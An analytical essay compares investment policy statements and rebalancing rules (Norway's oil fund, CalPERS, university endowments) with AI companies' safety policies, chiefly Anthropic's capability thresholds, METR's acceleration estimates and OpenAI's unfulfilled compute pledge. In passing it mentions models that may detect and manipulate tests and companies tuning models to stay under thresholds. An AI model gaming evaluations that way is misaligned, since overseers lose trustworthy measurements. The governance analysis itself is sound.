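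For example, suppose a fund has an expected return of 5% a year. By luck, it returns 20% in its first year, then 5% in its second, for an average of 12.2% a year. An investor puts in $100 at the start and, impressed by the first year's return, adds another $100 at the end of that year. She ends with $231, which works out to 10% a year. Morningstar's method would show a gap of 2.2 points, even though her second $100 earned the expected 5%.

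Ptak also warns against treating the gap as proof that investors are foolish. Investing part of every pay cheque or rebalancing regularly can also open a gap, so the gap is an awkward measure of an IPS's benefits. On this evidence, bad timing costs the average fund investor little, but a small minority make one very large decision that can go badly wrong. An IPS is therefore closer to insurance against a rare event than to a way of earning more every year.

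### Norway and California in 2008

Norway saves its oil and gas revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global, which was worth about 2,275 billion kroner at the end of 2008. Parliament passes the law that governs the fund, and the Ministry of Finance sets the target allocation. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money through a unit called Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). In the summer of 2007, before share prices collapsed, the ministry began raising the target for shares from 40% to 60%. Every party on parliament's finance committee except the Progress Party supported the change.

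The Norwegian government described the rule in its report to parliament covering 2008. New oil money arrives every month, and the fund uses it to buy whatever has fallen below its target share. If the allocation still drifts too far, the ministry orders a full rebalancing, which in a crash means selling bonds to buy shares. The ministry rebalances only a benchmark, the model portfolio it uses to judge NBIM's performance. NBIM could leave the real portfolio unchanged, but that would be a large and visible bet against the benchmark.

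NBIM's *Government Pension Fund*, the annual report for 2008, records that the fund received 384 billion kroner of new money and put all of it into shares. By December, 40% of the shares the fund owned were ones it had bought that year. Share prices fell so fast that shares still went from 53% of the fund to 50% in the last three months of the year. The slump also triggered a full rebalancing.

The fund lost 23.3% in 2008, the worst result in its history. It gained 25.6% in 2009, according to NBIM's *The results in brief*. By the end of 2009, money in the fund since the start of 2008 was down only about 4%, and the shares bought near the bottom had done much better.

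Ang and Kjaer say that Norway bought more shares than anyone else in the world in 2008 and 2009, and they credit the discipline of the rebalancing rule. Kjaer led NBIM from its founding until just before the crisis, so he isn't a neutral judge. The purchases also had other causes. The ministry was already moving to a higher target for shares, and high oil prices had given it a record sum to invest. We can't tell from the totals how much Norway would have bought under the rebalancing rule alone.

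By contrast, Ang and Kjaer report that the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), one of the largest US pension funds, deliberately sold shares during the crash and so missed much of the rebound. Shares fell from 60% of its portfolio in June 2007 to 52% a year later and 44% in June 2009, partly because prices fell and CalPERS was moving money into private equity. In 2008, for example, it sold about $370 million of Apple shares, which would have been worth $920 million by October 2011.

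CalPERS sold largely because it needed cash. It had promised money to private equity and property deals, and those payments came due during the crash. It also had to find cash when borrowers of its shares ended the loans. Its board had become nervous too. In the year to June 2009, CalPERS lost 23%, while large public pension funds lost 19% on average.

CalPERS had no formal rebalancing process until February 2009, so it had no rebalancing rule to break before then. The comparison is between a fund with a rule and plenty of cash and a fund with neither.

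After the crisis, Norway reviewed its rule and kept it. The ministry expected oil money to shrink relative to the fund, which would make full rebalancing more frequent and more expensive. In a simulation, looser limits reduced trading costs but slightly increased risk and slightly lowered returns. The government introduced a new version in 2012, with a band of four percentage points on either side of the target. Norges Bank's *The rule for rebalancing the equity share in the Government Pension Fund* (2018) proposed a narrower band and slower trading, because the fund had grown so large that its trades could move prices. Both revisions came in fairly calm years.

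### Investors who set their rules aside

According to Ang and Kjaer, many other funds had rebalancing rules in 2008 but failed to rebalance. Some decided that "this time is different", and others lacked the cash or could not take on more risk. They don't say how many funds this describes, so it is informed testimony rather than a measurement.

University endowments provide better data, though on a rule about spending. A typical policy lets the university spend a fixed percentage of the endowment's average value over the past three to five years. If the policy allows 5% of a three-year average, and the endowment is worth $100 million, $100 million and then, after a crash, $70 million, the university can spend $4.5 million. 5% of the current value would be only $3.5 million, so averaging protects the university's budget after a crash.

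Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, found that universities paid out less than their stated policies called for after losses, but didn't depart from the policies in the same way after gains. University budgets therefore suffered both because the endowment fell and because the university spent a smaller share of it than the policy allowed. The paper also documents the effects of such losses, including staff cuts.

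The hoarding was most marked where the endowment was worth about as much as it had been when the university's president took office. Presidents presumably don't want the endowment to shrink while they are in office. If so, the cause was changed incentives more than panic, because the policy no longer suited the president even though it still served the university. The hoarding also shows that people can break a rule by being too cautious, since the universities were holding back money that their own policies had set aside for a bad year.

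In the last quarter of 2018, the Norwegian fund bought a net 185 billion kroner of shares during a slump that left it with a 6.1% loss for the year, according to Bloomberg's *Norway’s $1 Trillion Wealth Fund Loaded Up on Stocks During Market Rout*. Norway was again raising its target for shares, this time from 60% to 70%, so the same doubt applies as in 2008.

The falls of 2020, 2022 and 2025 were weaker tests. Those of 2020 and 2025 reversed within months, so a committee that met quarterly may have had only one meeting at which it might have abandoned its rules. In 2022, US shares lost about 18% and US bonds about 13%, so a portfolio that began the year with 60% in shares and the rest in bonds would have ended it with nearly 59% in shares. An investor whose rule allowed shares to drift five points from their target before rebalancing could have followed it without trading.

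All three falls happened during the decade Ptak studied. The gap for US share funds over that decade was 0.4 percentage points a year, down from 1.2 for the decade that ended in 2021. That doesn't look like mass panic, but a ten-year average can't show what people did in any particular month.

### Whether keeping to the rule pays

NBIM's *Empirical Analysis of Rebalancing Strategies* (2012) used market data from 1970 to 2011 to compare portfolios that began with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. One drifted with the market, and the others were rebalanced to their targets in various ways. Volatility in this table measures how much returns vary.

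| How the investor rebalances | Annual return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.15% | 11.1% |
| Every month | 9.61% | 10.2% |
| Every year | 9.89% | 10.2% |
| When a holding is over 2 points off target for two months | 9.84% | 10.2% |

Every rebalancing method produced higher returns and lower volatility than letting the portfolio drift, and the choice of method made little difference. Rebalancing lowered volatility by limiting the proportion of shares. Shares usually grow faster than bonds, so a portfolio left alone comes to hold more of them, and they averaged 65% of the drifting portfolio. The higher return is less dependable, because it came from a period in which markets that fell tended to recover. NBIM notes that part of the benefit came from rebalancing between regions, for which it sees little theoretical support.

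Japan is the standard counterexample. Ang and Kjaer acknowledge that an investor who kept rebalancing between Japanese shares and Japanese bonds after 1990 would have lost money because shares kept falling. They reply that the same investor would have sold shares at high prices during the 1980s bubble, and that a sensible portfolio wouldn't be confined to one country. The reply is reasonable, but it applies only to investors who adopted the rule before the bubble.

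Norges Bank itself had become more guarded by 2018, when it concluded that a simple rule with a band was unlikely to raise returns by holding more shares when their prospects were good. It compared the rule with a portfolio that always held the same percentage of shares, whereas the 2012 analysis used one that never rebalanced, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that rebalancing is better than never rebalancing, but that investors shouldn't expect the rule to result in well-timed purchases.

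The Norwegian government says it rebalances mainly to keep the portfolio from straying too far from the mix its owner chose, rather than to raise returns. By that standard, a rule can succeed even in a year when it loses money. AI safety policies need a similar standard. If a company follows its policy and delays a model that later proves harmless, the outcome doesn't show that the rule was wrong.

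### Whether the document causes the discipline

Suppose a survey of 100 investors after a crash found that those with an IPS were much more likely to have kept their investments. This could happen even if the IPS had no effect. Say that 50 are disciplined by temperament and 50 are not, and that 40 of the disciplined investors have an IPS but only 10 of the others do. In the crash, 90% of the disciplined investors and 40% of the others keep their investments, whether or not they have an IPS.

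Among the 50 investors with an IPS, 36 disciplined ones and 4 others hold on, which is 80%. Among the 50 without one, 9 disciplined investors and 16 others hold on, which is 50%. The survey would find a 30-percentage-point difference, all of it due to who chose to write an IPS.

The evidence from 2008 is weaker than that imaginary survey would be. Norway's fund and CalPERS differed in their income, debts, owners and rules, and any of these could explain why one bought and the other sold. CalPERS adopted a formal rebalancing process in February 2009, but four months later it still had only 44% in shares. This is only slightly informative, because either the process hadn't yet taken effect or CalPERS was no longer aiming for 60%. The endowments had written policies and departed from them, so a written policy isn't sufficient. The policies may still have helped, because without them the universities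 might have cut their payouts even further.

A proper test would offer randomly chosen investors help writing an IPS and then wait for a crash. The savings and smoking experiments in the Philippines came closest to this design, but their contracts put people's money out of reach or at risk. An IPS that the investor can rewrite at any time does neither, so we can't assume the results apply to it.

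Target-date funds offer another way round the problem. A saver picks a fund by the year she expects to retire, and its manager rebalances a mix of shares and bonds, moving gradually into bonds as that year approaches. The saver never has to approve a purchase in a falling market. US employers often enrol new staff in one of these funds by default, so many savers didn't pick theirs, and their temperament can't explain why the rebalancing takes place.

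The economists Jonathan Parker, Antoinette Schoar and Yang Sun found in *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics* that target-date funds trade against the market, selling shares after they have done well relative to bonds. Their growth has thus turned many inattentive savers into contrarian investors. Savers can still undo this by selling the whole fund, but Ptak's figures for allocation funds, the broader group of funds that mix shares and bonds, suggest that most don't. The gap was 0.7 points a year in the latest decade and only 0.1 in the decade measured a year earlier. Riley's objection also applies to these numbers, and many of these savers hold their funds in workplace pensions, where people trade little.

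This is the best evidence that an investment rule can produce disciplined behaviour in people who haven't shown any discipline themselves. But the rule works because a manager carries it out without asking them. The case for the written document itself rests mostly on advisers' experience and the theory of precommitment.

### What helped investors keep their rules

Three conditions went with keeping a rule in these cases, and the order below is a judgement from a handful of examples.

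First, an investor needs **cash** to follow a rebalancing rule at all. CalPERS had created its own cash problem during the boom. It raised property from 5% of its portfolio in 2005 to 9.2% in June 2008, just as the property market was collapsing, and borrowed as much as 80% of the price in some deals. One investment ended up with a value of minus $305 million. A rebalancing rule would have required CalPERS to buy shares with money it had already promised elsewhere. By contrast, *The Norway Model*, a study of the Norwegian fund's strategy, says that the fund's long horizon and low spending needs left it exceptionally well equipped to bear short-term losses.

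CFA Institute's sample endowment policy sets a minimum level of easily sold assets for this purpose. An AI company that needed the revenue from its next model to pay for computing power would be in the same position as CalPERS, because its safety policy might require a delay that it couldn't afford.

**Automation** ranks next, below cash, because a fund that has run out of money can't carry out even an automatic purchase. Automation leaves investors with fewer decisions to get wrong during a crash. Target-date funds rebalance without consulting their investors, and Norway put new money each month into whatever had fallen below target. Such rules work only as long as the owner leaves them switched on.

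Owners are more willing to keep to written rules in a crash if they have accepted the possibility of a large loss in advance. Before the worst of the crash, the Norwegian finance ministry had sent parliament estimates of how the fund would have performed in past crises. It had also set out the short-term and long-term risks when it proposed the higher target for shares. Politicians who had approved the policy with this information could hardly call a large loss unthinkable. In its report on 2008, the ministry compared the year with simulated returns going back to 1900. It found that 2008 was one of the worst years in the series, but concluded that such a loss was not completely unexpected given the risks of the securities markets.

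This condition comes last because the evidence for it comes from only one country, where the public's patience was tested fairly briefly. *The Norway Model* reports widespread criticism at home during the crisis. Some of it was deserved, since NBIM's own investment choices had left the fund's 2008 return 3.4 percentage points below its benchmark. The fund had recovered all its losses by 2010, so Norwegian voters never had to support the rule through a slump as long as Japan's.

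## Triggers: portfolio bands and capability thresholds

Norway and the target-date funds could automate their purchases because anyone who knows the prices and the target allocation can calculate when a purchase is due. An AI company has no similar calculation for deciding whether its model could help somebody build a weapon, and this explains much of the trouble safety policies have had.

A good trigger is an observable event that people who dislike the consequences can't easily dispute. It has to be tied to a stated action and come early enough for that action to matter. An instruction to buy shares when they look cheap fails because trustees will disagree about what is cheap. A rule to review the allocation after a 20% fall names a clear event, but the review could end in any decision or none. A clause that took effect once the fund had run out of cash would also be clear, but it would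 come too late to help.

### A crash in a 60/40 portfolio

Suppose a $100 million fund has $60 million in shares and $40 million in bonds, with a band for shares of 55% to 65%. Shares then fall 40% and bonds rise 5%. The fund now holds $36 million in shares and $42 million in bonds, so shares make up 46.2% of its $78 million total, almost nine points below the bottom of the band. Since 60% of $78 million is $46.8 million, the fund must sell $10.8 million of bonds and buy shares with the proceeds to return to its 60% target.

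The IPS must also specify how far to rebalance. Reaching the edge of the band would require buying $6.9 million. CFA Institute's sample clause requires a return to within half the permitted distance from the target, which would mean buying about $8.9 million to reach 57.5%.

If bonds hold steady, shares drop out of this band after falling about 18.5%, so a fund that traded promptly would have started buying well before shares had fallen 40%.

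The calculation doesn't depend on what share prices do next. The $10.8 million purchase gains $7.2 million if shares return to their old price and loses $4.3 million if they fall another 40%. The trustees can disagree about which is more likely and still agree on what the rule requires today.

The band is this clear only because shares and bonds have market prices. A fund that owns office buildings or stakes in private companies relies on appraisals, which may come once a quarter and tend to lag behind a crash. Its trustees can disagree about how much of the portfolio is in property, and an investment officer who doesn't want to sell has some room to choose a valuation that keeps the fund within its band.

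### Dates, bands and traders who know the rule

Some investors rebalance on fixed dates rather than when an allocation leaves its band. A calendar rule is easy to follow and audit, but the market can crash and recover between two dates. In early 2020, US shares fell by about a third in five weeks, and they were back at a record by August. A 60/40 fund that rebalanced only on 31 December would have bought no shares during the crash and found them slightly above target at the end of the year. With a band of 55% to 65%, the same fund would have had to buy in March.

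Band rules have their own drawbacks. Somebody has to check the portfolio every day, and a fund can sit at 55.5% for years without anyone having to act. Many investors compromise by checking the portfolio on fixed dates and trading only if it is outside its band. NBIM's comparison of methods found little difference in results, so an institution can choose the rule it is most likely to follow.

Both kinds of rule let other people predict the trades. When shares have risen above their usual weight, large funds sell them and buy bonds, and shares return about 0.17 percentage points less over the next day, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (2025) by Campbell Harvey, Michele Mazzoleni and Alessandro Melone. Traders who predict these sales can sell first. Harvey and his colleagues estimate the cost to investors at about $16 billion a year.

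That is a lot of money in total, but little for any one fund. A price move of 0.17% against the $10.8 million purchase would cost the example fund about $18,000, which seems a fair price for a rule that people follow. A fund can also reduce the cost and keep its trigger precise by publishing the band but leaving the manager some choice over the day and size of each trade, much as Norges Bank proposed when it asked to trade more slowly.

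People could exploit a public capability threshold too. A company that knows exactly which test score requires expensive safeguards can tune a model, or the test conditions, to stay just below it. A competitor can plan to overtake the company at the point where it must stop. Unlike a share price, a model may also react to the test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The investors' remedy applies fairly well here. A company could publish the threshold and the required action but keep the test questions secret and let an outsider pick the test date.

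### The grey zone

Deciding when to test a model is the easy part. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment whenever "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold. It also required one after six months of accumulated improvements to a model that had finished its main training. The rule therefore combined a band, like those used for portfolios, with a fixed schedule. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that teams were sacrificing the quality of their tests to run them that often.

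Deciding what the results mean is much harder. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because fixed tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early. It also dropped a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the level it was worried about, explaining that the science was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be.

An observable trigger can still be a poor measure of danger. Under Anthropic's original policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help was supposed to trigger stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first specified, didn't justify them, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that called only for more testing and faster preparation.

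From then on, Anthropic had to make the case that each model was still well short of every threshold. In May 2025 it decided it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4 on chemical and biological weapons, so it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard that went with them. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous help, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers.

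Anthropic did this without having shown that the model was dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked on the policy at the company, wrote in February 2026 that it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even though more than nine months had passed and it had paid for a substantial randomized trial. He called this the grey zone. He now thinks he and others were mistaken to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough that the evidence would persuade governments to act.

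Suppose, for illustration, that a company considers a risk unacceptable if a model gives an untrained person a 5% chance of making a working weapon. Its testers estimate that the chance is between 1% and 10%, so the company can't tell whether the model exceeds the threshold. More testing would narrow the range, but a stronger model is likely to arrive before the testing ends.

An investor in that position would be stuck, but Anthropic could still act because its rule required action once it could no longer rule the danger out. ASL-3 was a fairly good trigger in that it came early and was followed by a stated action. Outsiders could observe it only poorly, though, because they had to take Anthropic's word for when its argument had stopped being convincing.

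The rule probably also worked because the required action was mild. Classifiers annoy some customers and cost money to run, but a company can accept that on suspicion alone. It would find it much harder to halt development on the same basis. Karnofsky argues that severe consequences distort the measurement, because staff who face a halt that their leaders consider harmful will keep finding reasons why a model is below the threshold or its protections are good enough. He had an interest in this argument, since he was defending his employer's decision to drop that consequence, but it is plausible. It applies equally to an investment officer who has to value an office building he doesn't want to sell.

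### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is its most ambitious attempt to quantify a danger. The worry is that AI that speeds up AI research could bring on every other danger faster than anyone can prepare for it. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic defined "faster" in three ways.

| Version of the policy | What Anthropic compares progress with | What it expects if the trend continues |
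|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February) | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | Not specified |
| 3.1 (2 April) | The pace it would expect without significant help from AI | Progress could speed up further |
| 3.4 (8 July) | That pace, and also the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help | Progress seems likely to speed up further |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a single model being able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which nobody can observe directly. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two tests, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if AI capabilities overall are improving at "double the rate of progress" and automation plausibly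 accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold increase. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the increase for that year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

It also doesn't mean that researchers have become twice as productive. In the same example, if computing power still triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold improvement. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to run at three times its usual pace. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI doesn't supply more of that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments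 matter equally. In that model, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so labour has to speed up ninefold in this example. Cotra estimates that the labour speed-up needed at the outset is between fourfold and ninefold.

A company therefore can't use a convenient measure such as the amount of code it writes. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with him, and even if his figures are right, overall progress could be well short of double.

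The July revision dealt with a case that the April wording had left open. Suppose progress on some index normally runs at 10 points a year. Good ideas are getting scarce, so the pace would have fallen to 5 without AI, but AI tools keep it at 10. That is double the pace without AI, which meets the first part of the April test, but it is no faster than before, so it doesn't meet the July test. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

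The change made the threshold harder to cross, four months before Anthropic announced that it had been crossed. It also made the test somewhat easier to check, because a company has records of how fast its models improved, while nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI.

### How Anthropic came to cross it

The first results did little to show that the measurement was reliable. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR (2026) concluded in an outside review that the report didn't adequately support this. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two.

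Anthropic was less certain in the unredacted version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of numbers in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

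METR published a larger study on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks, without payment, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

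The uncertainty is much larger than it would be in a portfolio. If a custodian bank measured shares with the same relative error around a limit of 55%, it would report that they made up between 41% and 77% of the fund. The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had met the same difficulty when it looked at the whole field. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration, one didn't, and several different curves fitted the data about equally well.

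Outsiders can't settle the matter by checking METR's work, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up its competitors. That may be a good reason, but a trigger is hard to trust if publishing the evidence for it would make the danger worse.

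Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Three days later, Anthropic published its safety assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and wrote that it didn't think the model met the threshold but wasn't certain. The next day, 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

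The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a particular model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy also allows for this, since Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores measure research that has already happened, and Anthropic had acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

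An investor doesn't face this problem, because a rebalancing trade is supposed to come after prices fall, so a trigger based on yesterday's closing prices is early enough. A safeguard has to be in place before a model can do the damage, so the company has to act on a forecast, which is much easier to dispute than a price. Anthropic's forecast gave it an earlier warning, but outsiders can't check that forecast because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

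### What happened once the threshold was crossed

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The policy lists what the company will do at this point:

- pursue ambitious research projects to protect its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by testing whether its own auditing methods work;
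- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on its progress in Risk Reports that an outside expert reviews.

These are substantial projects, and the logging in particular could reveal problems that nobody would otherwise notice. But the policy sets no dates for them. The dates and details belong in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". On 10 November, the company was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and said more reports would follow.

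Anthropic's two promises to delay also become relevant once the threshold is crossed, but both depend on how far its competitors have progressed and how well they contain the risk. To apply either promise, Anthropic would need to know a good deal about its competitors' unreleased work, and it concedes in the policy that it often won't have this information.

The result is a demanding test with a weak consequence. If a fund left its band, a comparable IPS would require it to improve its trading systems and report on them, but whether it had to trade would depend on what other funds were doing. Such a clause might be wise if a fund that traded alone would do more harm than good, as Anthropic argues about pausing alone, but it would still leave the trustees to decide during a crash.

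### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A precise number isn't enough to make a trigger. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over the next four years.

Unlike a target allocation, the figure applied to a base fixed in July 2023, so the commitment did not grow with the company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by then, it had promised the work 20 units over four years, an average of 5 a year. If it was using 500 units a year by 2026, it could keep the promise with 1% of them. OpenAI also set no yearly amounts, appointed nobody to check compliance and set no consequence for a shortfall.

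Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests. He relied on about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work.

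OpenAI has not published how much computing power it has put toward the promise. The four-year period runs until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that alignment work by other teams counts, so outsiders can't firmly establish that it broke the promise. Companies meter computing power closely because it is expensive, so OpenAI could easily have had an auditor report a quarterly figure. That would have served the same purpose as the custodian's monthly report to a pension fund.

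### Which commitments could have a trigger as clear as a band

AI companies promise several things that are countable, or nearly so. The limits in this table are examples, and a company would have to choose its own.

| Commitment | Possible trigger | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk assessment | Six months since the last one | Whether it is any good |
| Run a full set of dangerous-capability tests | Training compute up fourfold, or six months since the last full set | What the results mean |
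| Give safety research 20% of computing power | A quarterly average below 15% | Which work counts as safety research |
| Log all critical AI development | An audit that finds more than 1% of it unlogged | Which activities are critical |
| Maintain safeguards against misuse | An outsider shows a reliable way round them | How much harm it could do |

Each trigger would need an action with a deadline, such as moving computing power to safety research within a month or restricting access to a model until engineers have fixed its safeguards. A company can make most of the remaining judgements in advance, while conditions are calm. For example, it can define safety research before computing power runs short, just as trustees decide whether a convertible bond counts as a share or a bond before they need to trade.

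The commitments that matter most are harder to treat in this way. No simple measurement shows whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a weapon, or whether the argument that a catastrophe is unlikely is strong enough. More precise wording helps only a little. In May 2026, Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel weapons as the point where a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and added in a footnote that a small number might mean hundreds. This is clearer than the previous wording, which referred to significant help for threat actors, but experts would still have to decide whether a particular model had reached the threshold.

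For dangers like these, a company could set a clear trigger for a modest action some way before the point where it might have to take a drastic one. Anthropic itself writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For automated research, a company could name the index, the baseline period and the method of calculation in advance, have an outsider produce the figure each quarter, and start comprehensive logging by a fixed date if the figure passed 1.5. On METR's calculation from the August report, progress had already passed 1.5 by the summer, so the trigger would not have depended on whether 1.97 counted as 2.

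## Who may change the rule, and when

Even a very clear trigger is little use if the people it binds can change it as they get close to it. Suppose a company has promised to log all its AI development once progress passes 1.5 times its old pace. When progress reaches 1.4 times, the board raises the threshold to 2.5. The company has then followed its policy throughout without logging anything.

### Three ways out of a rule

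People who don't want to do what a rule requires can breach it, use an escape clause or amend it. Suppose an IPS requires trustees to keep 55% to 65% of a fund in shares, and shares have fallen to 46%. If the trustees don't buy more, they breach the IPS. If the IPS lets them suspend trading while the stock exchange is closed, and it is closed, they can use that escape clause. Or they can vote to lower the target to 45%, after which no trade is due.

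The fund buys nothing in any of these cases, but each leaves different evidence. If the fund breaches the IPS, an auditor who compares the trades with the IPS will find the breach. If someone invokes the escape clause, there is a record of it. If the IPS is amended, the trades and the IPS agree again, and only someone who compares the old text with the new one will see what happened.

In the override model, a rule restrains the decision maker only as much as the least burdensome way out of it. If the burden is 10 for a breach, 5 for using the escape clause and 1 for an amendment, the effective burden is 1. Careful work on an escape clause is wasted if amending the rule is easier than invoking the clause.

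Anthropic's first year under the RSP shows how a breach can lead to an amendment. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had changed the tasks in another test without first amending the policy, though the policy's wording may have required an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk, which seems right. The policy already required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report shortfalls to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter, but Anthropic also told the public.

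The version Anthropic published at the same time doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the buffer. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, and rushed tests are probably worse. Still, a pension board would scrutinize a manager who missed a rebalancing deadline and then asked for a later one.

Whoever interprets a rule can change its effect without changing its text. Under version 2.2, when the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company followed the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aimed to clarify the wording in the next update. The officer still makes these decisions under the current version.

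### How investors change an IPS

Investors normally review an IPS on fixed dates. The quarterly and yearly reviews in CFA Institute's samples take place whether or not anything has happened, so nobody has to report a problem to prompt one. The owner, or a board acting for the owner, approves any change. A manager may propose a change, as Norges Bank did when it asked for a narrower band in 2018, but a manager who has grown attached to an asset can't rewrite the limit on it.

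Advisers usually tell clients to amend an IPS when their own circumstances change, not because markets have moved. For example, a couple might retire early and need their money sooner than planned, or a pension fund might have more to pay out because its members are living longer. A 30% fall in share prices isn't by itself a reason to amend the IPS, because the investor chose the target knowing that such falls happen.

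The distinction can be hard to draw, because a recession that lowers share prices may also cost a client her job or reduce the donations a university relies on. A client may also discover that she can't bear losses she told her adviser she could accept. One test is to ask whether the committee would have wanted the same change if it had learned the same fact in a calm year. This test would allow a change after a client loses her job, but not one prompted by a feeling that shares have become dangerous, because nobody would have that feeling in a calm year.

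None of this stops a committee from panicking together. In the earlier example, a crash left a $100 million fund with $36 million in shares and $42 million in bonds, and its IPS requires it to buy $10.8 million of shares. Suppose the trustees meet on the scheduled date, take advice, and vote to lower the target from 60% to 45%, with a band of 40% to 50%. They have followed every procedure, and the fund no longer has to buy the shares. Worse, once shares have recovered by about 17%, the new band requires the fund to start selling them.

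Requiring the owner to approve changes to the rule guards against the manager's temptations but not the owner's own. This gap matters more at an AI company than at a pension fund with a hired manager, because the company's board is exposed to much the same commercial pressure as its executives.

### How Anthropic changes the RSP

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then publishes the new text and records the differences in a change log. The two people who propose changes also decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate, so they know better than anyone which clause will soon be inconvenient for the company.

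Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy has stayed much the same since 2023, except that the company now promises the public less notice. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. Under version 3.4, it may publish the new text on the effective date, so a change that adds or removes a commitment can take effect on the day outsiders first read about it.

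Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and the reviewers need its approval. It also has a say over reports that rest largely on comparisons with competitors. But the board only consults the Trust about amendments to the rule, so it could remove any of these powers even if the trustees objected.

The trustees do have indirect influence over the policy, because they can choose directors. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees eventually to select a majority of the board. The plan also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Trustees who had selected a majority could replace directors for loosening the policy, but only after the change was made, and only if shareholders had not taken that power away.

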